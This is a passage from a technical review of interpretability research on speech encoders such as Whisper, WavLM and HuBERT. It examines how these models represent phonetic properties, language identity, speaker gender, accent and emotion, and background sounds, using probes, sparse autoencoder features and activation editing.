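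Bharadwaj and colleagues provide further evidence that properties shared by several phonemes are useful units. They measured how far each WavLM frame extends along the vectors for voicing, nasality and other properties, then chose the speech sound whose PanPhon description matched best. The method needed less than a minute of labelled speech and could recognise sounds that those examples didn't include. The same measurements helped locate boundaries between sounds. After training on English, the method scored 75.1 out of 100 on the 95 other languages, against 66.5 for the best conventionally trained alternative. On the English training data, it scored 80.0, while the best alternative scored 89.6.

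These properties may be acoustic rather than articulatory. Choi and colleagues found that the effect of the lip-rounding vector depended on the data they used to compute it. In the English recordings, rounded and unrounded vowels differ mainly in their second and third resonant frequencies, and the English vector changed those most. In the other languages, the first and second differ more, and the vector computed from those languages changed those more. A vector for the lip movement itself would not necessarily vary this way. The researchers say they cannot tell whether their vectors represent phonological properties or just consistent differences in sound.

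There is good evidence that WavLM has directions that represent properties shared by several phonemes, whether articulatory or acoustic. The evidence about individual SAE features is weaker. The affricate features that Parra found and the neurons in Whisper tiny that responded to "j", "ch" and "sh" fit the same pattern, but the labelling method of Aparin and colleagues would assign phonemes to many features whichever explanation was correct. A more direct test would compare the directions in an SAE's dictionary with the vectors for voicing, nasality and other properties.

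### Comparison with brain activity

Aparin and colleagues also compared SAE features with electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp, from 19 people who had listened to 15 minutes of audiobooks. They selected 1,000 features from the last layer of each model, HuBERT and Whisper, all active at least once per second on average. They tested whether each feature's activation was related to the signal from one electrode at delays of up to half a second. After correcting for multiple tests, they found a significant relationship for about 1% of the Whisper features and 1.5% of the HuBERT features.

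Many of these features were active mainly during particular vowels, but not every time the vowel occurred. The abstract presents the result as a sign of alignment with human neural processing. A simpler explanation is that vowels are louder than most consonants, and brain activity follows changes in loudness. A vowel feature could then correlate with the EEG signal even if the brain and the model process that vowel in completely different ways. Including loudness in the statistical model would show whether the features explain anything that loudness doesn't.

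## Features for the language being spoken

Languages use different sets of sounds, so an encoder that represents phonemes already contains clues to the language. It may also represent the language itself, as a property that stays the same from one sound to the next. It is easy to confuse the language in the recording, the language token in Whisper's decoder, and the language of the text Whisper writes.

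For a French recording, Whisper normally predicts the French token and writes French. If the user asks for a translation, the token is still French but the text is English. A user can also supply the token instead, as *The Limits of Data Scaling* (2025) did to make Whisper large-v2 transcribe in a chosen language. Whisper has one vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens for all languages, as *Improving Code Switching with Supervised Fine Tuning and GELU Adapters* (2025) explains, so although the token influences the text, the decoder can still write German words after a French token. Whisper predicts only one language token even for code-switched speech, in which the speaker changes language partway through.

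An experiment that changes a transcript from German to Chinese may therefore have changed the model's estimate of the spoken language, the language token, or only the choice of words.

### How Whisper identifies a language

The copy of Whisper's code on Hugging Face detects the language in three steps:

1. The decoder receives the encoder's output and a single token that marks the start of a transcript. It scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token.
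2. The software sets the scores of all tokens except the language tokens to minus infinity.
3. The language token with the highest score is the answer.

Step 2 means that the procedure names a language even for music or silence.

The start token is the same for every recording, so any difference in the predicted language must come from the encoder's vectors. The decoder could infer the language from phonemes represented in those vectors, so successful detection is not evidence that the encoder has a feature for each language.

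Radford and colleagues tested how well Whisper could identify the language being spoken on FLEURS, a collection of the same sentences read aloud in 102 languages. Whisper was correct 64.5% of the time. Its training data contained nothing for 20 of these languages, which limits the possible score to 80.4%. On the other 82, the best Whisper model reached 80.3%.

Whisper learned its language tokens from labels produced by another classifier, some of which were wrong. Radford and colleagues found that most of the approximately 9,000 hours of training audio labeled as Welsh speech with English translation was English speech with English captions. A feature that seems to represent Welsh because it raises the probability of the Welsh token might therefore respond to certain kinds of English.

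### Editing the language estimate in the encoder

The most direct evidence about Whisper's encoder comes from Yanuka, Giryes and Alper's *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (2026). They developed their method mainly on two phone recognisers, POWSM and PhoneticXeus, which transcribe speech sounds instead of words. PhoneticXeus was trained without language labels.

At each layer, the researchers computed the average vector for each of 16 languages. Three points always lie in a plane, which has two dimensions, and in the same way 16 averages span at most 15 directions. These directions form what the researchers call the language subspace. They rescaled the vectors first, so that directions in which frames of the same language already vary widely count for less. To push German speech towards French, they changed each frame as follows:

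new frame = frame − frame's part in the subspace + French average's part in the subspace

Suppose a frame has two coordinates and only the first separates languages. If the frame is (0.8, 0.3) and the French average is (−0.5, 0.1), the new frame is (−0.5, 0.3).

Yanuka and colleagues edited the last three of POWSM's nine encoder blocks and the last five of PhoneticXeus's 19. They measured recall, the percentage of phonemes that the model still transcribed correctly. "Unshared" phonemes occur in the original language but not in the target language.

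| | POWSM, unshared | POWSM, shared | PhoneticXeus, unshared | PhoneticXeus, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall before the edit | 88.2 | 89.2 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Drop after editing towards another language | 77.7 | 22.9 | 72.8 | 18.2 |
| Drop after editing towards the average of all languages | 41.7 | 10.9 | 39.7 | 8.9 |
| Drop after an equal shift in a random subspace | 2.9–3.0 | 0.6 | 4.8–6.2 | 1.5–1.7 |

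The edit removed most of the unshared phonemes and far fewer of the shared ones. It also introduced phonemes that only the target language uses, 7.3 per 100 in POWSM's output and 4.6 in PhoneticXeus's.

The number of dimensions, 15, follows from the choice of 16 languages, so it does not show how many dimensions these encoders use for language. Seven directions were enough for a probe to identify the language reliably, but editing eight directions produced only 72% of the full effect on the output.

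When Yanuka and colleagues applied the same kind of edit to Whisper's encoder, the probability of the target language's token rose by an average of 0.20 and the transcript moved towards that language. Editing towards a third language or through a random subspace had neither effect. They conclude that the subspace controls Whisper's choice of language, but "influences" would be safer, because the average could reflect a complete switch in a fifth of the recordings or a small shift in all of them.

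The edit might also change the transcript by changing the language token, which then leads the decoder to write in another language, or the edited frames might affect the choice of words directly. Holding the token fixed while editing the encoder would separate these effects.

### Code-switched and unfamiliar languages

Yanuka and colleagues also trained a probe on Whisper's encoder to score how strongly a stretch of speech resembles each language. In recordings of bilingual speakers who switched language once, a stretch scored 0.28 lower for its own language than when the model processed it alone. In recordings spliced together from two speakers' clips in different languages, the score was 0.11 lower than when both clips were in the same language. The second comparison is better because its baseline also joined clips from two speakers. The stretch's audio was identical in each comparison,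 so its frames must include information about the language spoken elsewhere in the recording.

This context causes errors in the phone recognisers. When PhoneticXeus processed each stretch of the bilingual recordings alone, it recognised some phonemes that the two languages do not share, but it missed 79% of these when both languages were present. Recomputing only the language part of each frame from a two-second window removed 58% of the loss in PhoneticXeus and 36% in POWSM, and changed error rates on single-language speech by less than 0.35 percentage points. A shorter context therefore gives a better estimate of the local language, although the same frames may need a longer context for other purposes.

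Skipping the last encoder layers can also change the language of Whisper's text. In *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically*, Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025) passed the output of earlier layers of large-v2 to the decoder. They tested seven languages that had little or no training data. In one Javanese example, the normal transcript contained many Indonesian words, while the transcript from layer 29 of 32 was closer to the speaker's Javanese. Across the Javanese test set, the character error rate fell from 41.3% to 36.1%.

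Results improved for five of the seven languages, though not always to a useful level. The character error rate for Kyrgyz fell from 138.2% to 100.5%, which is still about one error per character.

Shim and colleagues suspect that the last layers are more closely tied to the meanings of words in languages that Whisper has learned. As evidence, they used the encoder's vectors to match spoken sentences with their spoken translations. In the final layers, the matching accuracy was well above chance even after they removed sentences with names, loanwords and other words that sound alike in both languages. The last layers therefore represent some of a sentence's meaning independently of how it sounds. The matching result does not establish why Javanese came out as Indonesian, because skipping layers also removes other information.

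### Finding language neurons in SeamlessM4T

The language subspace combines many coordinates, but Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026), in *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech–Text Models*, looked for single neurons. They mainly studied SeamlessM4T v2, which transcribes speech and translates both speech and text. It has one encoder for speech, another for text, and a text decoder that serves both. They count any coordinate of an intermediate activation as a neuron, including those in attention and normalisation layers, so the term covers more than the MLP neurons discussed so far.

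The researchers generated 1,000 spoken sentences in each of five languages: German, Spanish, French, Mandarin and Japanese. They used one synthetic voice throughout, so differences between speakers could not explain why a neuron responded to a particular language.

The neurons were ranked by average precision, which measures how well a neuron's activation separates one language from the rest. Suppose three of ten recordings are German, and they rank first, second and fourth from highest to lowest activation. The German share of the recordings up to each of those ranks is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the average precision is the mean of these, 0.92. In a set with five equally common languages, a neuron unrelated to language would score about 0.2.

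For the encoder, Nakai and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the whole recording. The decoder's activations change as it writes, so they ranked its neurons separately at several steps, chiefly when it was generating the first, sixth and eleventh tokens. They distinguished two types of decoder neuron by the task:

| Type | Task used to find it | Input language | Output language |
|---|---|---|---|
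| Language-representation neuron | Translation into English | Varies | Always English |
| Language-control neuron | Transcription | Varies | Same as the input |

During translation, the output is always English, so a neuron that separates the languages must reflect the input language. During transcription, the input and output languages change together, so the ranking cannot show which one a neuron reflects. Testing whether a neuron controls the output requires changing its activation. The distinction between input and output languages does not apply to the speech encoder, which receives only the audio and produces the same activations for both tasks.

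In the speech encoder, the neurons that best identified German were concentrated in layers 4 to 10 of 24. In the text encoder, they were most common in the first layer, probably because spelling and script reveal the language immediately. In the decoder, language-representation neurons were mainly in self-attention at step 1. At step 11, they were mainly in cross-attention, which reads the encoder's output. Nakai and colleagues give no similar breakdown for language-control neurons.

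Only 5% to 7% of the decoder's top language-representation neurons for speech were also among those for text, compared with an overlap of 14% to 15% between randomly chosen sets. The decoder therefore appears to use largely separate neurons to represent spoken and written input.

### Changing the output language through the decoder

Nakai and colleagues then fixed the highest- and lowest-ranked language-control neurons at their median activations while SeamlessM4T transcribed speech. Fixing neurons from step 1, random neurons, or neurons from the middle of the ranking had almost no effect. The table gives the results for neurons from the later steps, in percent.

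| Spoken language → target | Tokens in target script, step 6 | Tokens in target script, step 11 | Probability of target language, step 11 | Same neurons, repeating text, step 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German → Chinese | 75 | 86 | 73 | 32 |
| German → Japanese | 61 | 83 | 71 | 23 |
| French → Chinese | 78 | 89 | 58 | 51 |
| French → Japanese | 65 | 87 | 40 | 26 |
| Chinese → German | 92 | 96 | 75 | 59 |
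| Chinese → French | 51 | 72 | 54 | 31 |
| Japanese → German | 89 | 95 | 73 | 77 |
| Japanese → French | 34 | 44 | 14 | 24 |

The script columns and the last column show only whether tokens use the Latin alphabet or East Asian characters, so they cannot distinguish German from French or fully separate Chinese from Japanese. The probabilities come from fastText, a program that identifies the language of written text, and are consistently lower than the script figures. For French speech pushed towards Japanese, 87% of the tokens used East Asian characters, but the fastText probability for Japanese was only 40%.

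For the last column, SeamlessM4T repeated written sentences instead of transcribing speech. The speech encoder is not used in this task, so the neurons must be acting within the decoder. They influence which language the model writes, regardless of the language spoken. The average effect on repeated text was about half that on transcripts.

Changing the language often damaged the text. In a manual check of sentences steered from German to Chinese or the reverse, half of the transcripts broke down into repetition with neurons from step 11, compared with 10% with random neurons. The remaining transcripts usually kept the meaning but not always the grammar. In one example, the words were Chinese but the verb stayed at the end, as in the German sentence.

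The method worked less well on Qwen2-Audio, which combines Whisper large-v3's encoder with a language model. Pushing German transcripts towards Chinese changed between 26% and 32% of the tokens, depending on the step, while pushing Japanese transcripts towards French had no effect. Nakai and colleagues analysed only the language model in this system, so their results do not show whether Whisper's encoder contains language neurons.

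### A language or a common sound

No SAE study appears to have isolated features for individual languages in a speech encoder. Aparin and colleagues' dictionaries are poorly suited to finding them, because HuBERT was trained only on English and the training audio for the Whisper dictionaries contained no Chinese speech.

Methods developed for text models could be adapted to speech by counting frames instead of tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) builds on a method that measures how often each neuron is active in each language and selects the neurons with low entropy, much as Kawamura and colleagues did for classes of sound. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) compares activations on 1,000 English sentences and their translations, then selects the three features that differ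 most.

In speech, both methods could select a feature that responds to a sound common in one language. Suppose a feature for the rolled "r" is active in 4% of Spanish frames and 0.1% of English ones. A ten-second clip has 500 frames, so the feature would be active in about 20 frames of a Spanish clip and usually in one or none of an English clip. It would identify the language almost perfectly, and its entropy would be 0.11, where the maximum for two languages is 0.69. Yet it would respond just as strongly to an English speaker rolling an "r".

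A minimum activity level helps only partly. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) considers only features that are active in at least 98% of the examples and 10% of the tokens in some language. The "r" feature would fail this test, but a feature for a common vowel might pass. Comparing the same sound in different languages would be more informative. A feature for Spanish should be active during a Spanish "m" and inactive during an English "m", while the "r" feature would be inactive during both.

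The same objection applies to the language subspace. The average of all Spanish frames partly reflects which sounds are common in Spanish, so moving every frame towards it could favour Spanish phonemes even if the subspace contained only phoneme directions. Yanuka and colleagues limited this effect by using at most two frames of any phoneme from each recording, but a phoneme that a language lacks still cannot contribute to that language's average.

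The spliced recordings are better evidence that the encoder represents language itself, because the score for a stretch of speech changed although its sounds did not. The directions used in the edit may still contain phoneme information. To test this, researchers could compute the difference between languages from shared phonemes only, such as the average Spanish "m" minus the average English "m", and check whether adding it to Whisper's frames still changes the language token.

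## Features for the speaker's voice, accent and emotion

Simple probes can identify a speaker's gender and accent from Whisper's encoder, although a speech recogniser has no obvious need to represent either. Glazer and colleagues averaged the frame vectors of each recording in large-v3 and trained probes on the averages to recognise gender and four accents (Indian, New Zealand, South African and Welsh). Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, did the same for gender, accent and age group in Whisper medium, using recordings from Common Voice, a collection of speech recorded by volunteers. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) covers seven speaking styles in large-v2.

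| Model | Trait | Best score | Chance | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-v3 | Gender | 94.6% | about 50% | 25 of 32 |
| Large-v3 | Four accents | 97.0% | 25% | 22 of 32 |
| Large-v2 | Seven speaking styles | about 83% | 14% | Last |
| Medium | Gender | F1 0.94 | 0.50 | 9 of 24 |
| Medium | Five accents | F1 0.70 | 0.19 | 17 of 24 |
| Medium | Five age groups | F1 0.40 | 0.20 | 13 of 24 |

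F1 combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The two accent results differ widely, but this may be due more to the recordings than to the models. If the same people speak in the training and test recordings, a probe can learn their voices instead of their accents. *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (2026) warns that random splits may inflate accuracy for gender and accent in early layers. Bourrel and colleagues put no speaker in more than one of their Common Voice sets.

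An encoder could keep information about the speaker because it helps with speech recognition. The resonances of a vowel depend on the size of the speaker's vocal tract, so a model that represents the voice may be better at identifying vowels. Training may also never have removed the information, because whatever is in the residual stream stays there unless a later block cancels it.

### Detecting a trait and erasing it

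Aparin and colleagues tested how many SAE features carry information about each trait. For gender, they used 5,000 recordings from LibriTTS. For accent, they used 1,500 recordings each of American, British, Indian, Irish and Scottish speakers from VCTK, a collection of read sentences. For emotion, they used the English part of ESD, in which speakers read sentences in an angry, happy, neutral, sad or surprised voice.

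As in their vowel experiment, they ranked the features by Fisher score and tested classifiers first with only the highest-ranked features, then without them. This time they trained the classifiers on the reconstructed activations instead of the features.

About 10 to 150 features (at most 2.4% of the dictionary) captured most of the relevant information for the two-class tasks, which were gender and clean versus noisy speech. The five-class tasks needed about 500 to 3,000. Removing the information completely took about 2,000 features, a third of the dictionary.

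As with vowels, a few features can be enough to detect a trait that many other features also carry. Suppose one feature identifies a speaker's gender correctly 98% of the time, and 101 others each do so only 60% of the time, with independent errors. The first feature is enough for detection, but if researchers remove it, a majority vote among the other 101 is still right about 98% of the time. Errors in a real model are not independent, so the weak features would add less, but a classifier can still combine them.

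The number of features needed for detection may also be an overestimate, because the Fisher score rates each feature separately and can rank many features that respond to the same cue near the top. A method that chose features for what they add to each other might need fewer. Aparin and colleagues think accent needs so many features because it depends on several cues, including individual speech sounds and intonation. In both tests, accuracy changed faster than it did when removing or keeping random features, so the ranking did find features that matter.

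Some of the features may identify speakers rather than traits. VCTK has roughly 400 sentences per speaker, so 1,500 recordings of one accent could come from as few as four people, and Aparin and colleagues do not mention keeping speakers apart. The emotion results are also limited, because ESD was also in the SAE's training data, with the highest weight of any collection. The dictionary may therefore represent these acted emotions better than emotion in ordinary conversation.

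*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* describes a more concentrated pattern in a model that generates speech. The researchers compared emotional and neutral versions of the same text in the same voice. Only a small subset of features was much more active in the emotional version, and the researchers used the top six to steer the model towards each emotion. This is compatible with the AudioSAE results because six features may be enough to change how speech sounds, even if hundreds of others are more weakly associated with the emotion.

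### Why an analysis of Whisper tiny found no gender feature

The informal analysis of Whisper tiny that plotted one attention head per layer also looked for gender and accent features. Its author trained an L1 dictionary on the last encoder layer, with 1,152 features, three times the number of dimensions in the layer, then ran Common Voice recordings through it and picked out the features with the strongest activations. A classifier trained to predict gender from the top few of these features identified almost none of the women as women.

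The author compared 25 recordings from each of five accent groups and found a few features whose activations differed between the groups. With 1,152 features and only 125 recordings, some such differences would occur by chance.

The failure on gender is more likely to come from the choice of features than from the recordings, because Bourrel and colleagues also used Common Voice. The features with the strongest activations may respond to any kind of speech, whereas Aparin and colleagues chose features for how well they separated the groups. Common Voice also has more recordings by men than by women, and a classifier trained on unbalanced data can score well by predicting "male" almost every time.

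The dictionary was also hardly sparse. About 52% of its features (some 600) were active at once, compared with an average of 0.8% in AudioSAE. Features that are active this often are unlikely to be specific, as with EnCodec. Whisper tiny may also represent gender less clearly than larger models, or lose that information by the last layer. In Whisper medium, gender was easiest to read from layer 9 of 24.

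The way researchers combine frames could matter too. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow, 2024) trained separate probes at ten evenly spaced positions in each recording, using large versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned to transcribe speech. In the last four layers, probes could predict gender from the first and last frames but performed close to chance in between. The first and last frames often contain silence, so the models had probably used attention to move the information there.

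If Whisper tiny does something similar, a gender feature might be active in only two of the 500 frames in a ten-second recording, so averaging over all 500 would almost hide it. The analysis does not specify how the frames were combined.

A probe trained on the original 384-number vectors would help distinguish these explanations. If the probe could identify gender, the problem would lie in the dictionary or the choice of features. If it could not, the model or the layer would be a more likely cause.

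### Separating the attributes of a singing voice

Gender and accent each depend on many measurable properties of the voice. *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* tests whether SAE features separate such properties better than a model's original coordinates. The study covers HuBERT, WavLM, the music model MERT, and AST, which was trained to label everyday sounds. The recordings are of 20 professional singers using ten techniques, such as vibrato and trills.

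The researchers first trained probes to find the layers that best distinguish the techniques. HuBERT reached 73.0% accuracy at layer 3 but 59.8% at layer 12, while AST reached 82.0% at layer 12. They then trained SAEs on the selected layers and measured 88 attributes of each of 400 test recordings, including pitch, loudness and irregularities in vocal cord vibration. For each attribute, they fitted a linear regression to predict it from the SAE features and computed two scores.

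Informativeness measures how accurately the features predict the attribute. Completeness measures how few features the prediction needs. In its standard form, it is:

completeness = 1 − H(p) / log N

Here p is each feature's share of the total weight in the regression, H is the entropy, and N is the number of features. Completeness is 1 if a single feature has all the weight and 0 if all features share it equally.

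| Features sharing the weight equally | Completeness, 2,048 SAE features | Completeness, 768 original coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

The SAE features predicted the attributes about as well as the original coordinates, except at the sparsest settings, and had higher completeness. Part of the difference in completeness may come from how it is calculated. As the table shows, a prediction that uses 20 of 2,048 features scores higher than one that uses 20 of 768 coordinates. The researchers point out that completeness should rise when fewer features are active, provided the predictions stay equally good. Their averages cover only the ten highest-scoring attributes for each measure, so they do not show how well the SAE separates the other 78.

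The attributes that the features could predict depended heavily on the layer. In WavLM and HuBERT, features from early layers predicted pitch best, which fits the earlier finding of pitch neurons in the first layers of MelHuBERT. Resonant frequencies, which help distinguish vowels, were easier to predict from layer 12.

### Whispering, laughter, sighs and breathing

Aparin and colleagues also searched for single features that identify a vocal sound. They used a reference set of 1,000 samples of speech and other sounds. For each label, they took every feature that was active on samples with that label and tried thresholds in steps of 0.1 across its range of activations. They counted a feature as a match for the label if its F1 score exceeded 0.5 at any threshold.

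| Sound | HuBERT layers with a match | Whisper layers with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Whispering | 1–5 | None reported |
| Laughter | 1–6 | 1, 6 and 9 |
| Sighs and sneezes | Within 1–7 | Within 1–7 |
| Breathing | None reliable | None reliable |

Feature 6106 in layer 4 of HuBERT is a useful clue to whispering, but its F1 of 0.6 makes it a poor detector. If 20 of the 1,000 samples contained whispering, for example, this score could mean that the feature correctly flagged 12 of them and wrongly flagged 8 others.

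For rare sounds, the search could also produce matches by chance. If only two samples contained a sneeze, an unrelated feature would have a 1 in 500 chance of being most active on one of them, which is enough for an F1 of 0.67. About 12 of the 6,144 features would pass this way. With five sneezes, the expected number falls to about 0.1. Aparin and colleagues do not report how many samples had each label. But chance alone would produce matches in every layer, and the matches for sighs and sneezes stopped after layer 7.

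They suggest that breathing had no reliable feature because the models represent it in a distributed way. Missing labels could also explain the result. People breathe audibly while they read aloud, but an audiobook recording is labeled "speech". A feature that responded perfectly to breaths would be active in many such recordings, and the search would count each one as an error. Marking the breaths in a few hundred speech recordings would show whether this happened.

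### How much of a frame describes the speaker

Aparin and colleagues did not look for features that identify individual speakers. Most of the evidence on speaker identity comes from probes, which can be highly accurate even when speaker identity accounts for little of the vector's variance. Suppose the coordinates of a frame vector have a total variance of 1, and one coordinate is always 0.1 for one speaker and −0.1 for another. That coordinate distinguishes the two speakers perfectly but accounts for only 1% of the variance.

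In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) measured this share in wav2vec 2.0. They predicted the vector from the speaker's identity, the phones, the words, the grammar and acoustic measurements such as pitch, rather than predicting the speaker from the vector. They left out one kind of information at a time and recorded how much more of the vector's variance went unexplained.

An ordinary probe identified speakers from single frames with 94.5% accuracy and phones with 70.3%. But leaving out the speaker affected the reconstruction less than leaving out the phones or the acoustic measurements. The speaker contributed even less in a version fine-tuned for transcription, while the top layers of a version fine-tuned to identify speakers represented almost nothing except the speaker.

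These figures measure only what speaker identity adds to the other information. If a man's low voice affects the vector through its pitch, the acoustic measurements already account for that effect. The total influence of the speaker's voice is therefore larger than that of the speaker label. Speaking style shows a similar pattern in Whisper large-v2. *Heard but Not Heeded* reports that the model's representations of different styles have almost the same geometry, although a probe can distinguish them.

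Directions for speakers and for speech sounds may also be largely separate. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) compares them by averaging the vectors for each speaker and each phone, then finding the main directions in which each set of averages varies. Shen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the two sets of directions are orthogonal in wav2vec 2.0. If so, removing information about the speaker should do little damage to information about the words. *Eta-WavLM* (2025) describes a linear equation that removes speaker identity from WavLM's vectors. A classifier was much less accurate at identifying speakers from the resulting vectors.

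### Removing gender and accent from a recogniser

Krishnan and colleagues tested whether a recogniser uses gender by removing it from each layer in turn and measuring the change in WER. They used LEACE, which gives the male and female groups the same average vector while changing the vectors as little as possible, so that no linear probe can separate the groups. When gender was removed from an early layer, the next block restored it almost completely, partly because the vectors still contained traces that only a non-linear classifier could read. The last two layers could not restore it.

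| Model | Test recordings | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | Audiobooks | 2.76% | 2.77% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Other read sentences | 23.96% | 24.18% |
| HuBERT | Audiobooks | 2.07% | 2.90% |
| HuBERT | Other read sentences | 19.23% | 21.57% |

Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect as minimal, which is fair for wav2vec 2.0, but HuBERT made 40% more errors on audiobooks. Erasing an unrelated property in the same way would have shown whether HuBERT needs gender information or is just more sensitive to changes in its layers.

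Bourrel and colleagues shifted gender instead of erasing it. For recordings by men only, they added a direction from male to female voices to every frame at one layer. In Whisper medium, the share of these recordings that a probe classified as female rose from 5.5% to 99.9% at the next layer, and from 5.1% to 96.5% at the last. The decoder therefore received vectors that the probe mostly classified as female, yet WER fell only from 12.81% to 12.57%. In wav2vec 2.0, a similar shift faded before the last layer and WER rose slightly.

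They reran 22 of their most informative settings, which also covered age, accent and HuBERT, and none lowered WER by 0.7 percentage points or more. Because they had chosen these settings after a wider search, even the small improvements may be partly luck. The result for Whisper suggests that its decoder makes little use of the direction the probe uses to predict gender. Earlier layers could still use the speaker's voice to interpret vowels. If those layers finish doing so before the shift is applied, this would be consistent with the small effects on WER.

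Accent may be harder to remove without harming recognition, because accents differ in the speech sounds themselves. In *ACES*, Parekh (2026) found eight directions in layer 3 of wav2vec 2.0 that distinguish seven English accents, and halved each frame's component along them. Average WER rose from 32.7% to 33.0%, and the gap between the best and worst accents widened from 21.3 to 21.7 percentage points. WER rose by 0.7 points for Welsh speakers and fell by 0.1 points for American speakers.

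Parekh concludes that the directions for accent overlap with those the model needs to recognise speech. This is plausible, since a direction that separates Welsh from American vowels could also help distinguish one vowel from another. But the changes are small for a test with 100 recordings per accent, and Parekh does not compare them with the effect of halving eight random directions.

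## Features for music, noise and silence

Whisper's encoder represents background sounds, such as sirens, even though they contribute nothing to a transcript. In *Whisper-AT*, Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023) tested the first large Whisper model on ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 five-second recordings of 50 kinds of everyday sound. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a linear probe on each of the 32 encoder layers. The probe on the last layer identified the sound with 87.0% accuracy, compared with 2% for guessing.

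When the classifier used a weighted average of all layers, its accuracy was 90.2% for Whisper, 82.2% for the largest HuBERT and 78.5% for a noise-robust version of wav2vec 2.0. Accuracy fell in the deeper layers of the other speech recognisers that Gong and colleagues tested, but Whisper's deepest layers still carried the information.

The last layer does lose some detail. On AudioSet, which has 527 labels for ten-second YouTube clips, the researchers measured average precision for each label and took the mean. A linear classifier scored 20.3 out of 100 using only the last layer and 32.4 using all layers. A small transformer that read all layers scored 41.5, not far below the 45.9 of AST, a model trained specifically to label sounds.

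The ESC-50 probes were tested on sounds without speech, so they don't show whether Whisper represents background sounds while someone is talking. In *Whilter*, Ravenscroft, Close and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the frozen encoder of Whisper small to find unwanted sounds in speech from the internet. It detected background music with an F1 score of 77.9% and noise with 63.2%. The same kind of classifier on the general audio model BEATs scored 84.0% and 69.3%. Whisper's frames therefore contain information about music under speech, though less than BEATs's frames do.

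Glazer and colleagues found a similar distinction in large-v3. A probe on layer 27 of 32 separated the "clean" and "other" parts of LibriSpeech with 90.0% accuracy. However, that split is based on how well a recogniser transcribed each speaker, so the probe may have detected accents and unusual voices as well as noise.

### Why a transcriber might keep background sounds

Gong and colleagues argue that Whisper identifies the noise and then interprets the speech accordingly. Rain, for example, has energy at the same high frequencies as "s". If the encoder represents rain, later layers could treat a faint hiss as weaker evidence for an "s".

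Gong and colleagues mixed each of the 50 sounds into clean speech and measured how much WER rose as the speech dropped from 100 times the noise's power to one-tenth of it. WER tended to rise less for sounds that the last-layer probe recognised well. Some sounds were easy to recognise but still caused many errors, which they attribute to overlap with the speech. They conclude that Whisper must be able to recognise a sound to be robust to it, but that this is not always enough.

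The correlation does not establish that Whisper uses the identity of the noise. A church bell may be easy both to recognise and to separate from speech because its energy is concentrated at a few frequencies. A better test would be to erase information about one sound from the encoder and check whether WER rises mainly for speech mixed with that sound.

The no-speech probability is another possible reason for the encoder to represent non-speech sounds. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that the decoder that writes the transcript also produces this estimate. The encoder's output must therefore contain something that separates speech from silence or music, but this doesn't require separate representations of rain and keyboards.

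The training transcripts may also contribute. In their follow-up study, Aparin and colleagues point out that internet recordings of silence, noise or music may come with arbitrary text, which Whisper learns to associate with the sound. If many videos end with music and the same caption, for instance, a representation of music helps the model predict that caption.

Whisper sometimes transcribes words from recordings without speech, even though it encodes information about non-speech sounds. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that large-v3 hallucinated on 61.9% of the silent recordings in its benchmark. Glazer and colleagues trained probes on the decoder's activations for 400 speech and 400 non-speech recordings, concentrating on non-speech that Whisper transcribed as coherent words. In decoder layers 10–28, the probes separated the two groups perfectly. However, the probes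 used activations at the final token, after the decoder had written its text. Hallucinations come from a small set of recurring phrases, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*. The probes may therefore have detected those phrases instead of the sounds.

### Sirens, keyboards and mixed sources

Gong and colleagues' result prompted Sadov to look for individual features that represent background sounds. He searched ESC-50 for the recordings that most strongly activated each feature in his AudioSet dictionary, which covers block 16 of the first large model, about halfway through the encoder.

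| Feature | Sounds with the strongest activations |
|---|---|
| 9077 | Keyboard clacking |
| 5098 | Laughter |
| 0 | Noise across all frequencies, especially outdoors |
| 9823 | Bird and insect calls |
| 17967 | Bells, buzzing and honking |
| 5713 | Sirens, animal cries and infant cries |
| 10170 | Coughing and infant cries |
| 2641 | Coughing, laughter and sneezing |
| 1750 | Animal bleating, human laughter and bird calls |
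| 7186 | A pause after a repeated sound |
| 6374 | Silence before a sound |

Several of these features respond to sounds that come from very different sources but often have similar acoustics. Sirens and cries are loud tones with a gliding pitch, and both bleating and laughter can consist of a quick series of bursts. Like the neurons that Kawamura and colleagues found for coughs and barks, such a feature may respond to one acoustic pattern. Playing Whisper a synthetic tone with a gliding pitch would test whether feature 5713 can be active without the sound of an animal, an infant or a siren.

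The choice of recordings could also make a feature look mixed. AudioSet has a label for screaming, but ESC-50 does not. For a feature that responds to screams, Sadov's search would therefore return only the next-best matches, which might well be sirens and cries.

Sadov chose these 11 features by hand from a dictionary of at least 17,968 and did not measure how reliably each one detects its sound. The list shows that a dictionary can contain recognisable features for background sounds, but not how common such features are.

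### Sorting features into speech, sounds and music

Aparin and colleagues tried to count the features for different kinds of audio in Whisper small and HuBERT BASE. They calculated how often each SAE feature was active in recordings of speech, environmental sounds and music, both as a share of frames and as a share of clips.

A feature belongs to a domain if its frequency there exceeds its frequency in every other domain by at least a threshold τ:

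f(domain) − f(other domain) ≥ τ

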